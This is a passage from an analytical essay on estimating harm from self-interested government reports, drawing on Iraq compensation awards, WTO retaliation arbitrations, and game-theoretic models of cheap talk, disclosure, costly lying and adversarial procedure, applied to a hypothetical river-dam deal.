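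Iraq did challenge facts in its written replies. It argued that the prevailing winds had kept most of the smoke away from Iran, and that Iran had no scientific basis for its claims because it had taken no samples in 1991. The panel found ample evidence that pollutants had reached parts of Iran and let the studies go ahead.

The last batch of claims fared worst. The panel recommended awards of about $252 million on claims of about $50 billion, or 0.5%, according to the American Society of International Law's *UN Commission Awards Compensation for Environmental and Public Health Damage*, which Payne wrote while working at the Commission. Without that batch, awards on environmental claims would be about 14% of the amount claimed, so the table's 6.2% is a poor guide to how any one claim was likely to do.

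### Trade arbitrations

If a country loses a WTO case and does not comply with the ruling, the winner may ask to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The retaliation must be equivalent to the harm, so the winner must estimate its lost trade. If the loser objects to the estimate, arbitrators set the amount under Article 22.6 of the WTO's rules on disputes. As with Iraq, who broke the rules is already settled, and the two sides are arguing about the amount.

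| Case | Claim | Respondent's estimate | Award | Award ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas, US against European Communities (1999) | 520 | negligible or nil for goods | 191.4 | 37% |
| Meat labels, Canada against US (2015) | 2,400 | 43 | 805 | 34% |
| Meat labels, Mexico against US (2015) | 713 | 48 | 227.8 | 32% |
| Washing machines, South Korea against US (2019) | 711 | not known | 74.4 | 10% |
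| Olives, EU against US (2025) | 33.5 | 0 to 6.15 | 13.64 | 41% |

All sums are in millions of US dollars a year. The banana figures come from the WTO arbitrators' decision, *European Communities* (1999), and the meat-label figures come from Bown and Brewster (2017), *US–COOL Retaliation*. For olives, the claim and the American estimates come from the Office of the US Trade Representative's statement to the arbitrators, *Opening Statement of the United States of America* (2025). Kanth (2025) reported the olive award in *WTO*, but put the EU's claim at about $30 million, which would make the ratio 45%.

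The arbitrators cut every claim by more than half. But wherever the respondent's own estimate is known, the award exceeded it, sometimes by a larger factor than the claim exceeded the award. Canada claimed three times what it was awarded, while the United States' estimate was about one-nineteenth of the award, so the American figure was much further off when measured against the award.

These five cases are not a random sample of arbitrations. They leave out, for example, the European case against American tax breaks for exporters, in which the arbitrators tied an award of about $4 billion to the size of the subsidy. The size of a subsidy is easier to check than the value of lost sales, so claimants in such cases may have less room to exaggerate.

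### Canada's missing cattle

The meat-label case shows where such large gaps come from. From late 2008 the United States required labels on beef and pork to state where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. This made it more expensive for American meatpackers to handle Canadian animals alongside American ones. The WTO found that the rule discriminated against foreign livestock, and Canada claimed $2.4 billion a year.

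About $0.8 billion of that was for lower prices inside Canada, where farmers had to sell more of their animals. The arbitrators rejected this part entirely, and Bown and Brewster think they were right. Canada had counted the farmers' losses but not the savings to the Canadian meatpackers and consumers who bought the animals. If the price of an animal falls by $10 and farmers sell 100 of them at home, the farmers lose $1,000 and the buyers save the same amount.

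Canada claimed the other $1.6 billion for lost exports, which the United States put at $43 million. The two governments' total estimates therefore differed by about $2.36 billion, and two-thirds of the difference came from how much they thought Canada would have exported without the labels.

The arbitrators' formula for lost exports was

loss = *P*₁*Q*₁ − *P*₂*Q*₂

where *P*₂ and *Q*₂ are the actual price and quantity of Canada's exports, and *P*₁ and *Q*₁ are what the price and quantity would have been without the labels. Customs records contain the second pair. Nobody could observe the first pair, so each side had to estimate it, usually from past trade.

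Canada's estimate used data starting in September 2005. The United States had banned Canadian cattle in 2003 because of mad cow disease and lifted the ban in 2005, so Canada's data began just as its exports were recovering from almost nothing. A model that projects this recovery forward will predict that exports keep climbing long after they are back to normal. Bown and Brewster used simple trends in public data to show how much the choice of starting date can matter. The trend from 1989 to 2008 predicted that the United States would import about 2.2 million cattle in 2015 from Canada and Mexico combined. The trend from 2004 to 2008 predicted 4.5 million from Canada alone, twice its highest annual sales to the United States before the labels. The same five years would have been a bad choice for Mexico, because they predicted that its exports would fall to zero by 2014.

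Bown and Brewster picked these periods to make a point, and they say outsiders cannot tell which of the arbitrators' choices led to the $805 million. Still, this is the same baseline trick as in the river deal, and it works without false data.

The US estimate also relied on a convenient assumption, that the cost of labelling did not discriminate against imported animals, although the WTO had already ruled that it did. A model with this assumption will show little harm to imports. The arbitrators dismissed the model, and Bown and Brewster regret that the arbitrators did not explore a corrected version.

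The two sides also used different data. Canada preferred weekly counts of animals crossing the border, which an American animal-health agency had collected for its own purposes. The United States preferred monthly trade statistics, which its officials had checked for errors. The two datasets gave quite different results, and each side had a respectable statistical argument for its choice. Bown and Brewster worry that governments may collect or publish less data if opponents can use it against them, which would leave a future assessor with even less evidence.

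Bown and Brewster also think the award was far too high. It implies that Canada and Mexico together would have sold $3.9 billion of livestock to the United States in 2014 without the labels. Their best year before the labels was 2007, when they sold $2.5 billion, and there was a global recession between then and 2014. If Bown and Brewster are right, Canada overstated its losses by more than its award ratio suggests.

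### What a low ratio can mean

An award ratio combines two things:

award / claim = (true harm / claim) × (award / true harm)

Only the first term on the right measures exaggeration. The second is the share of the real harm that the tribunal recognised, which is usually unknown. If a tribunal recognises half of the real harm and awards 30% of the claim, the state claimed about 1.7 times the real harm. Someone who assumed the award equalled the real harm would think the state had claimed about 3.3 times the real harm.

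The law can exclude real losses from compensation. According to the UN Compensation Commission's *Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel of Commissioners* (2002), governments could not recover the costs of the military coalition against Iraq or the salaries of regular employees whom they would have paid anyway, so a ministry could accurately report what it paid such employees to clean up oil and still receive nothing for it. WTO awards leave out losses from before the deadline for complying with the ruling, which in the olives case was January 2023. The Spanish industry puts its losses at €260 million since the duties began in 2018, according to Olive Oil Times. Even if that figure is accurate, much of it would fall outside the award.

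Missing proof was a bigger problem for the environmental claims against Iraq. ASIL reports that the panel accepted that smoke from the oil fires had reached Iran, but Iran could not show that the smoke had damaged the ancient sites in its claim. In other claims, the panel recognised that some damage had occurred but could not separate Iraq's share from ordinary pollution by oil platforms and terminals, so it recommended no award. The true harm in those cases was above zero, so an assessor that treated the awards as estimates of harm would badly underestimate it. The panel had warned in 2001 that some countries lacked good records of their environment from before the war, and downstream states tend to lack such baseline records too.

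Sometimes two states claim for the same loss. In the bananas case, the United States wanted compensation for fertiliser and other American goods used to grow Latin American bananas. The WTO arbitrators refused because the countries that grew the bananas could claim for the same lost sales. One of them, Ecuador, won an award of $201.6 million a year later. Each government may have described its own losses accurately, but an assessor that added the two claims would have counted some of the harm twice.

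The award also depends on what the tribunal assumes would have happened without the unlawful measure. The banana arbitrators asked the United States to recalculate its losses under four import systems that Europe might lawfully have used. The results ranged from $326.9 million to $619.8 million, and two of them exceeded the original claim of $520 million. The arbitrators then chose a fifth system, in which the volume and price of bananas stayed the same and only the import licences changed hands. They also measured the value of trade, whereas the United States had used companies' costs and profits. With both changes, they arrived at $191.4 million.

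American duties on Spanish olives were meant to offset farm subsidies, and American law presumed that the whole subsidy passed from the growers to the companies that process the olives. The WTO had ruled against that presumption, so the arbitrators needed to know how much of the subsidy a lawful inquiry would have found to pass through. The United States argued for 100%, which would have meant the same duties and no harm. 陳 (2025), in *美國對西班牙熟橄欖雙反案之授權報復金額仲裁判斷*, explains that the arbitrators used 0% as a default because nobody had a figure from a lawful inquiry, and that earlier arbitrators had done the same. The arbitrators in the olives case did not find that the processors got none of the subsidy. The USTR statement cited a study of dairy products that put the share at 65%.

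Two features of WTO arbitration would make honest claims look exaggerated. Arbitrators cannot award more than the claimant asked for, so the ratio of award to claim cannot exceed one. And arbitration happens only if the respondent objects to the amount, so modest claims may never reach it. Suppose three honest states each suffer a harm of 100 but cannot measure it exactly, and claim 70, 100 and 130. Perfect arbitrators would award 70, 100 and 100. The claims are right on average, but the average ratio is 92%, because the cap prevents the first state's underestimate from offsetting the third's overestimate. If respondents contest only the claim for 130, the record will contain a single case, with a ratio of 77%.

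The cap also encourages a government to ask for more than it expects to get, even if it is honest about the uncertainty. If the harm could be anything from 50 to 150, a government that claims 100 can't recover more than that, so its lawyers will probably advise asking for 150.

These explanations probably don't account for the whole gap. In the five trade cases, the claims were 2.5 to 10 times the awards, and at least one claim, Canada's, included a large item that counted losses and ignored gains. Overstatement is probably common in contested trade claims, and a factor of two or three would not be unusual. The environmental claims against Iraq do not support even a rough figure like that, because so many failed for lack of proof.

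### Using the ratios as a prior

Suppose the assessor in the river deal estimates the harm by multiplying the outside state's claim of 1,800 by an award ratio. The ratio for environmental claims against Iraq gives a harm of 112, Canada's ratio in the meat-label case gives 604, and Mexico's gives 575. The deal is worth 600 to the upstream states, so it would fail with Canada's ratio and pass with Mexico's, even though the same arbitrators decided both claims in the same proceedings.

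The ratios are more useful as a prior, a rough set of probabilities the assessor holds before looking at the evidence in the case. It might start with a 20% chance that the claim is accurate, a 60% chance that it is three times too large, and a 20% chance that it is ten times too large. These weights are invented, though the trade cases suggest a centre near three. The harm is then 1,800, 600 or 180, with a probability-weighted average of 756. On that estimate, the deal does more harm than good.

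Now suppose the assessor learns that the planned reservoirs can hold back at most 15% of the dry-season flow. Even at the claimed cost of 90 per percentage point, the harm cannot exceed 1,350, so the claim of 1,800 must be wrong. The other two possibilities now have probabilities of 75% and 25%, the average falls to 495, and the deal looks acceptable. An assessor applying a fixed multiplier could not have used this fact.

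Arbitrators have made similar checks. In a dispute over American restrictions on internet gambling, the WTO's *United States* (2007) compared the revenue figures Antigua relied on with the country's reported exports and GDP. The arbitrators also wrote to the International Monetary Fund and the regional central bank. They awarded Antigua $21 million a year. A government that wants compensation has reason to make an industry look large, but it may have had none when it reported the same industry's exports years earlier.

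An assessor should choose its comparison cases carefully and remove any items that the tribunals would have refused on legal grounds or that another state is also claiming. It should also widen the range for a deal that has not happened yet. Most of the harm in both records had already begun, so the tribunals could examine invoices, customs data or polluted beaches. The harm from an unbuilt dam is a forecast, so the claimant can overstate it more easily and the assessor has less evidence to check.

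If governments learned that the assessor was cutting every claim to a third, they would triple their claims, and an honest state with a harm of 480 would have to claim 1,440 to be credited with 480. Governments could also present their losses in whatever form had the best record. The Commission's table shows that individuals' fixed-sum claims did far better than governments' claims, so a ministry might submit 50,000 small claims from farmers instead of one large claim for ruined farmland.

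## What can be learned from a single interested source?

A fixed multiplier treats all governments' claims alike. To learn something from one government's report, the assessor has to ask what that government would have reported if the facts had been different. If it would have sent the same report anyway, the report carries no information about the facts, however detailed it is.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. For two possibilities, minor harm and serious harm, it reads:

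odds of minor harm after the report = odds before it × P(report | minor) / P(report | serious)

Here P(report | minor) is the probability that the source would send this report if the harm were minor, and P(report | serious) is the same for serious harm. Suppose the assessor in the river deal starts out thinking the two equally likely, and the upstream states report minor harm. They would certainly say so if it were true, so everything depends on what they would say if it were false:

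| Chance that they would report minor harm even if it were serious | Probability of minor harm after the report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 100% | 50% |

In the last row, the assessor discounts the report completely and stays at 50%. It does not become more confident that there is harm, because the government would have denied the harm whether or not it was real.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the source is honest. A ministry that always halves its model's figure lies every time, but an assessor who knows this can double the reported figure to recover the original. A sincere official who would see a 4% cut in any data gives the assessor no information. A report's usefulness therefore depends on how the source's reports vary with the facts, which depends a good deal on how hard it is to lie.

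### Cheap talk

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check. A well-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. They looked for equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that neither side can improve on by changing its own part. In every equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but showed that the theorem is correct.)

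To see why, suppose the harm to the outside state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. The state knows the figure and wants the assessor's estimate to be 50 above the truth. It doesn't want more than that, perhaps because it hopes to buy cheap power from the dams and would lose out if the deal collapsed. On the 0-to-1 scale economists use for this model, the bias is 0.05.

If the assessor believed exact figures, a state with a harm of 300 would report 350. If the assessor learned to subtract 50, the state would report 400, and so on. Exact figures therefore cannot stay credible, but broad categories can, because reporting the next category up would raise the assessor's estimate by much more than the state wants.

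The boundaries must be placed so that a state whose harm lies on one is indifferent between the two categories. Otherwise, states just below the boundary would gain by claiming the higher category. A state on the boundary wants an estimate 50 above it, so that point must be halfway between the midpoints of the two categories, which the assessor uses as its estimates. Each category must therefore be wider than the one below it by 200, which is four times the bias.

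With three categories, the widths are *w*, *w* + 200 and *w* + 400. They must add up to 1,000, so *w* is about 133:

| True harm | Assessor's estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 to 133 | 67 |
| 133 to 467 | 300 |
| 467 to 1,000 | 733 |

On the 0-to-1 scale, the cut-points are 0.133 and 0.467. A fourth category will not fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the other three would need widths of 200, 400 and 600, a total of 1,200.

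In his lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) derives the same kind of solution algebraically and adds that the words for the categories are arbitrary. Names of football teams would work as well as "low", "medium" and "high". There is also always an equilibrium in which the sender's messages are uninformative and the receiver ignores them.

The loss of detail can lead the assessor to a wrong decision. An outside state with a true harm of 480 falls in the top category, so the assessor estimates 733 and wrongly rejects a deal worth 600. If the assessor had promised in advance to accept whatever figure the state named, the state would have named 530 and the assessor would have rightly accepted the deal. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, cites a proof by the economist Wouter Dessein that handing over the decision like this beats cheap talk when the bias is small.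 In this example, it does so for any bias below 250. But the assessor would have to be sure of the bias, since an outside state that wanted to stop the deal would name 1,000.

Cheap talk becomes less informative as the bias grows. With a bias of 10 the state can make seven categories credible, with 100 only two, and with 250 or more none. A government seeking compensation usually wants the highest possible estimate, so its bias is far above 250, and the assessor learns nothing from assertions that nobody can check, however long or fluent they are.

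Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, found that giving the assessor data of its own can make the source's messages less informative. One plausible reason is that the source has less to fear from exaggerating too much when the assessor's data will pull the estimate back towards the truth.

### Evidence that a source can withhold but not fake

Suppose the upstream ministry has a laboratory's flow study. It can publish the study or say nothing, but it cannot alter the results. The reported cut in flow is equally likely to be 4%, 8%, 12%, 16% or 20%, and the ministry wants the assessor's estimate of the cut to be as low as possible.

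An assessor that gives no thought to motive might read silence as the average, 12%. A ministry with a result of 4% or 8% would then publish, since the truth is better for it than the assessor's guess. But if those ministries publish, silence can only come from one of the others, and the assessor should revise its reading of silence:

| Results that might still be hidden | Estimate if the ministry is silent | Who now gains by publishing |
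|---|---|---|
| 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 12 | Ministries with 4 or 8 |
| 12, 16, 20 | 16 | Ministries with 12 |
| 16, 20 | 18 | Ministries with 16 |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody |

At the end, the assessor can infer a 20% cut from silence as clearly as from the study. Economists call this *unravelling*, and Kartik traces the idea to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. The assessor learns everything from one interested source, even if the source has no goodwill. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) showed that a rival source may be unnecessary in such cases if the decision-maker thinks strategically and knows the relevant variables and the source's preferences.

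The same reasoning applies to vague statements. If the ministry knows the cut but says only that it will be "between 4% and 15%", the assessor should read this as 15%, because a ministry with a lower figure would have disclosed it. The reasoning also applies to selected results, such as the single model run out of thirty that the upstream ministry sent in the earlier example. If the assessor knows there were thirty runs, it can ask for the others and treat a refusal as a sign that they look worse.

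Unravelling breaks down if the ministry might really have no study. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* illustrates it with a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a good result announces it, but one with a bad result stays silent, and buyers can't distinguish it from a seller with no result.

In the river deal, suppose there is a 50% chance that the ministry never did the study. Ministries with results of 4%, 8% or 12% still publish, but those with 16% or 20% now hide among the ministries that have nothing to show. There is then a 50% chance that the ministry has no study, in which case the expected cut is 12%, and a 20% chance that it is hiding a bad one, in which case it is 18%. Together these make a 70% chance of silence, so the assessor's estimate on meeting silence is

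(0.5 × 12 + 0.2 × 18) / 0.7 = 13.7%

At 40 per percentage point, the estimated cut of about 13.7% is a harm of 549, and the deal passes. If the hidden study gave 20%, the true harm is 800. A ministry with no study is also worse off, because the assessor assumes a cut of 13.7% instead of 12%. If the chance that no study exists were only 10%, only ministries with a 20% result would stay silent. The estimate would rise to 17.1%, a harm of 686, and the deal would fail.

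So it matters a great deal whether the study exists, and an AI system can often find evidence about this without flow data. For example, a lender may have required the study, or the ministry may have advertised for a contractor to do it. At Xayaburi, the claim that data were missing was believable because Pöyry had listed more than 40 studies that still had to be done. But a ministry that expects bad news has a reason not to commission a study. If similar projects normally have one and it would have cost little, its absence is suspicious.

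Unravelling also stops if the reader is too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this with a simple laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Senders could disclose or withhold private information, and receivers had to act on the disclosure or the silence. If unravelling worked, senders would gain nothing by staying silent. But senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

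Players in a laboratory experiment can find out within minutes what a silent sender was hiding, but someone assessing a dam may wait decades to learn the true harm, if anyone ever measures it. An AI assessor therefore cannot count on experience to make it sceptical, so it has to work out what silence means before it sees the outcome.

### When a false report costs something

Kartik gives several reasons why lying usually has a downside for the liar: an audit may expose the lie and lead to a penalty, falsifying records takes work, and people may dislike lying. Visible facts can also limit a lie. In *Little Green Lies*, Munro (2016) gives the example of a rancher who cannot credibly claim that all of their steep mountainside could be ploughed. An outside state faces a similar limit if satellite images show how much land it irrigates.

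Kartik's model adds such a cost to the cheap-talk setting. In its simplest version, the source has two concerns. It dislikes estimates that miss its preferred figure, and it dislikes departing from the truth in its report. Both losses grow with the square of the distance, and a number *k* sets how heavily the cost of misreporting weighs against the other loss. With *t* for the true harm, *r*(*t*) for the report and *b* for the bias, reports that reveal the truth must satisfy

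slope of *r* at *t* = *b* / (*k* × (*r*(*t*) − *t*))

The slope is how much the report rises when the true harm rises by one unit. The equation balances what the source gains by seeming slightly more harmed against what it loses by telling the slightly bigger lie needed to seem so.

Keep the bias at 50 and let *k* be 0.5, so that misstating the harm by 100 costs the outside state half as much as an estimate that misses its preferred figure by 100. The solution is then:

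| True harm | Report | Assessor's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 37 | 100 | 37 |
| 480 | 580 | 480 |
| Above about 878 | 1,000 | 939 |

Nearly every state inflates its report, but the assessor knows how much to subtract. Exaggerating hurts the state and gains it nothing. Yet the state can't safely stop, because an assessor that expects inflation would take an honest report of 480 to mean about 381. Kartik compares this with stock analysts whose firms do business with the companies they rate. These analysts tend to inflate their recommendations, even though accuracy helps their pay and reputation.

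Larger harms need a proportionally smaller correction. Reports are 2.7 times the true harm when it is 37 but only 1.2 times when it is 480, because the exaggeration levels off at about 100. An assessor that scaled every claim by one award ratio would be wrong about either small harms or large ones.

The method stops working near the top of the scale. When the true harm is more than about 878, the source has no room left to exaggerate in proportion, so it always claims 1,000, and the assessor can't tell these cases apart. Kartik proved that some cases must always be indistinguishable when the scale has an upper limit, although the group shrinks as the penalty for lying grows. If there is almost no penalty, reports become extremely inflated and reveal little more than cheap talk would. The most extreme claims are therefore the least informative, even when the harm is severe in every case in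 the group.

The cost of lying still makes a large difference. With the same bias of 50, the assessor now recovers the exact figure across most of the range, whereas cheap talk could separate only three levels of harm. The cost of lying also reverses the earlier advice about letting the state name its own figure. Kartik found that when *k* is at least 0.25 and the bias is no more than 187.5 on this scale, interpreting the state's reports works better than handing over the decision.

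### Weighing the source's interests

These models assume that the source cares about the assessor's estimate in one particular way. A government may also care to some degree about getting the assessment right, or about the people affected. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* gives a formal account of how a listener should allow for such mixed motives. It treats a piece of advice as a choice by the speaker, who values an action *a* by the listener as

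*J*(*a*) = λ*L*(*a*) + (1 − λ)*S*(*a*)

*L*(*a*) is the listener's reward from the action and *S*(*a*) is the speaker's own. The weight λ (lambda) measures the speaker's benevolence, from 0 if the speaker cares only about its own reward to 1 if it cares only about the listener's.

The speaker then chooses what to say. The probability that it makes statement *u* is

P(*u*) ∝ exp(β × the sum over all actions of *J*(*a*) × π(*a* | *u*))

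The sign ∝ means "proportional to". π(*a* | *u*) is the probability that a naive listener, who takes advice at face value, would do *a* after hearing *u*. β (beta) measures how reliably the speaker picks the statement that serves its aims, and at β = 0 the speaker picks statements at random.

The vigilant listener works backwards from the statement by Bayes' rule:

P(*L* | *u*) ∝ P(*u* | *S*, *L*, λ) × P(*S*) × P(*L*) × P(λ)

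The left side is the listener's belief about its own reward after hearing the advice. The first term on the right is the probability of that advice, given both parties' rewards and the speaker's benevolence. The other three terms are the listener's prior beliefs about the speaker's reward, its own reward and the speaker's benevolence. If the listener already knows *S* and λ, it only has to infer its own reward.

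An invented example shows how the terms interact. A government advises the assessor to approve a deal. Approving a good deal is worth +1 to the assessor, approving a bad one is worth −1, and rejecting any deal is worth 0. Half of all deals are good, β is 4, and a naive listener would always follow the advice. After the advice to approve, the probability that the deal is good is:

| Government's own gain from approval | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
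|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 97% |
| 1 | 66% | 96% |
| 3 | 50% | 92% |

A large private gain is enough to explain the advice, so the advice gives the assessor less reason to think the deal is good. This matters much less if the government is benevolent.

The paper's experiments found the same pattern in people. In the first, 626 American adults judged recommendations about credit cards, houses and medical treatment. The adviser on credit cards, for example, was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and stood to receive a referral bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants trusted the advice less as the bonus grew, but the drop was smaller for advisers they thought benevolent. Average answers correlated with the model's predictions at between 0.94 and 0.99. But a much cruder rule, benevolence minus incentive, explained individual answers about equally well, so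 this experiment alone does not show that people reason according to the model.

The second experiment separated the two explanations. Another 555 adults faced similar choices, but now the adviser's reward rose with their own, as when the two people split a referral bonus. Larger incentives now increased trust, which the model predicts and the crude rule does not. The experimenters had excluded 83 people who did not understand that the rewards rose together, so the result describes people who understood the incentives.

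An AI assessor should ask which conclusion would benefit a source, and whether the source would also lose if that conclusion were wrong. It would be a mistake to mark down every source with a large stake. For example, an upstream state whose own capital draws its drinking water just below the dam has a large stake in the flow forecast, but it wants much the same thing on that question as the downstream state.

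### Admissions

The same reasoning explains why a statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. For example, if the government in the table that gains 1 from approval and has a λ of 0.5 advises approval, the probability that the deal is good rises from 50% to 66%. If it advises rejection, the probability that the deal is bad rises from 50% to 97%, because a government with that motive would almost never advise against a good deal.

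In the river deal, the upstream states have a reason to understate the harm and none to overstate it, so the assessor can treat their figure of 80 as a likely minimum and give little weight to their implied claim that the harm is no larger. An admission without a number can also be valuable. Pöyry was advising the Lao government when it conceded that nobody had adequately assessed Xayaburi's effects across the border, and that concession is more persuasive than its recommendation to build.

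But a government that knows how much weight admissions carry can make one just to appear candid. Suppose the upstream states admit to damaging fisheries and raise their estimate of the total harm from 80 to 120. This costs them 40 if the estimate sets compensation, but nothing if it only determines whether the deal goes ahead, because 120 is still far below the 600 that the deal is worth to them. The assessor may then conclude that they are unusually candid. If it raises λ from 0.5 to 0.9, their advice to approve moves the assessor to 96% instead of 66%.

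An assessor can protect itself by believing the admission without giving more credence to the source's other claims. It can also ask how much the admission weakens the source's case. The effect is small if the assessor would have found the fact anyway, or if the harm admitted is too minor to change the decision. An admission may even serve the speaker's interest. An environment ministry that is fighting the energy ministry over a dam may be happy to report the damage, and so may a government that wants to use its dam as a threat.

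### What the assessor would have to know

All these results depend on the assessor knowing which way the source is biased, how strongly, and what the source knows. In Kartik's model, everything except the true harm is common knowledge. Both sides know what motivates the source and what it would lose by lying, and each knows that the other knows.

Errors about any of these can undo the correction. Suppose the assessor believes that the outside state wants an estimate 50 above the truth, when it really wants one 300 above. With a true harm of 480 and the same cost of lying, the state's best report is about 747. The assessor follows the right procedure but, because it has the wrong figure for the motive, takes off only the usual 100, arrives at 647, and rejects a deal it should have accepted.

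An AI system can often work out the direction of a motive from the report's purpose. The motive's strength is harder to judge, though the value of power contracts and the size of the loans at stake give some indication. It is usually even harder to determine what a ministry knew when it kept silent.

The vigilance model can handle some of this uncertainty because it uses probabilities for the speaker's reward and benevolence rather than exact values. If the government gains 1 from approval and the assessor thinks λ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, advice to approve moves the assessor's estimate to 78%. But the assessor needs a basis for those probabilities, and if it relies on the source's own account of its good intentions, it is back to cheap talk.

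## Does hearing both sides cancel out the bias?

Hearing from a second government with the opposite motive doesn't always make up for a motive the assessor can't measure. The simplest way to use both governments' estimates is to average them. In the river deal, the average of 80 and 1,800 is 940, almost twice the true harm of 480, so the assessor would wrongly reject a deal worth 600.

Averaging favors whichever side tells the bigger lie. The upstream states can understate the harm only down to zero, while the outside state can overstate it without limit. Any claim above 1,200 from the outside state blocks the deal, even if the upstream states report no harm. Averaging the two factors separately is no safer. The flow figures of 4% and 20% average to 12%, which happens to be right, but the cost figures average to 55 instead of 40. The resulting harm estimate, 12 × 55 = 660, also blocks the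 deal.

Economists have made a better case for listening to opposed sources. How far it holds depends on whether the sources can fake their evidence.

### Evidence that nobody can fake

In the earlier example, the ministry could withhold its flow study but not alter it, and the possible results ranged from 4% to 20%. Suppose the outside state also has a copy of the study, and the assessor naively reads silence as the average, 12%. The ministry will publish a result of 4% or 8%, and the outside state will publish a result of 16% or 20%. Neither gains by publishing a result of 12%, but in that case the assessor's guess is already correct. The assessor therefore ends up with the correct figure every time, without considering anyone's motives.

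Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can replace sophistication in this way if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings, the decision-maker needs both competition and scepticism. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise the condition for full disclosure: whatever the truth is, somebody who holds the evidence must want the truth known. In the river example, the copy matters as much as the opposed interests. Without the copy, the ministry could hide a result of 20% and the naive assessor would stay at 12%.

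Opposed parties may also look harder for evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers a decision-maker who pays others to investigate, can't see how hard they work, and can reward them only according to the final decision. Two advocates for opposite sides then do better than one neutral investigator, because they either find more or cost less. A neutral investigator paid this way has little reason to keep looking after finding evidence for one side, since evidence for the other may cancel it and leave the decision where it started. Governments in a dispute over a deal already have the advocates' incentives, because what they gain depends on the decision.

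*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties worked better, even when the lone arbitrator was on average as well informed as they were. The advantage came from choosing which party bears the burden of proof, and so loses if nobody proves anything.

Suppose serious and minor harm are equally likely. The upstream states have a 90% chance of having proof of which it is, the outside state has a 30% chance, and each side publishes only proof that helps its case. Neither publishes anything. If the harm is serious, this happens when the outside state has no proof, which is 70% of the time. If the harm is minor, it happens when the upstream states have no proof, which is 10% of the time. The probability of serious harm is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or about 88%. The assessor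 should rule against the upstream states, because they were more likely to have proof and would have published it if the harm were minor.

### When both sides can lie

Shin suspected this advantage might depend on the parties being unable to fake their evidence. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2022) analyzes what happens when they can. Two parties know the same fact and want opposite decisions. Each reports a figure and faces a penalty that grows with the size of its lie. A decision-maker who sees only the two reports then chooses between two options, such as approving or rejecting a deal.

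In this setting, complete honesty can't last. Suppose the assessor expects both sides of the river deal to be honest, but the upstream states report a harm of 595 and the outside state reports 605. The assessor has to approve or reject the deal. If it would approve, the upstream states can get their deal by reporting 595 when the true harm is 605. If it would reject, the outside state can block the deal by reporting 605 when the true harm is 595.

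The parties could still lie in a pattern that the assessor can decode, but Vaccari argues that such patterns are implausible. In one of them, the upstream states report 400 whenever the true harm is between 400 and 600, and the outside state always tells the truth. This pattern lasts only if the assessor would reject the deal when both sides reported 500, even though both reports favour approval. A sensible assessor would conclude that the harm was 500 and approve, so the upstream states would gain nothing by lying and would stop. Vaccari proved that every equilibrium in which the decision-maker always chooses correctly depends on similarly implausible beliefs.

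In the equilibria that Vaccari finds plausible, each side sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, and the assessor can't predict which. Suppose that the decision is worth 200 to each side, that misstating the harm by 1 costs 1, and that the assessor initially thinks the harm is as likely to be above 600 as below it. Because the sides are evenly matched, the assessor follows whichever report is further from 600.

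With a true harm of 480, an honest upstream report is 120 below 600. To overturn it, the outside state would have to claim more than 720, which is a lie of over 240 for a prize of 200. It tells the truth instead, and the upstream states have no need to lie. With a true harm of 560, a claim just above 640 would overturn an honest upstream report, and a lie of about 80 is well worth telling. The upstream states therefore can't rely on honesty, and both sides gamble:

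| True harm | Chance that each side tells the truth | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| 500 or less | 100% | 0% |
| 520 | 80% | 18% |
| 560 | 40% | 42% |
| 590 | 10% | just under 50% |

The same happens in reverse above 600, and both sides are honest again from 700. The truth comes out most reliably when one decision is much better than the other, because the lie needed to change the outcome is then not worth telling. Mistakes are common only where they do little damage. Wrongly rejecting a deal with a harm of 560 loses 40, and the expected loss (the loss times the chance of a mistake) never exceeds about 19 in this example.

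But this depends on lying being expensive. If lying cost a third as much, each side could afford a lie of up to 600, and both would be honest only when the harm was below 300 or above 900. In the river deal, where the true harm is 480, the assessor would then make the wrong decision 42% of the time.

An assessor can learn a lot when the two reports favour the same decision. If both figures are below 600, the outside state's figure is true, because in this model the outside state never understates the harm.

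When the sides are unequal, the assessor should demand more from the side that would find bigger lies worth telling. Vaccari's decision-maker considers the largest lie each side would find worth telling in an evenly balanced case, and treats the two as cancelling out. Suppose those lies were 200 for the upstream states and 50 for the outside state. If the upstream states then reported 400 and the outside state 650, the assessor would be undecided, whereas a plain average of 525 would lead it to approve the deal.

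Vaccari also confirmed Shin's suspicion. Two parties who can lie with some downside to themselves will sometimes mislead the decision-maker, so a neutral investigation leads to better decisions if it is precise enough and likely enough to succeed. An independent river gauge and farm survey could therefore be more useful than any number of extra submissions from the two sides.

### When the dispute is over an amount

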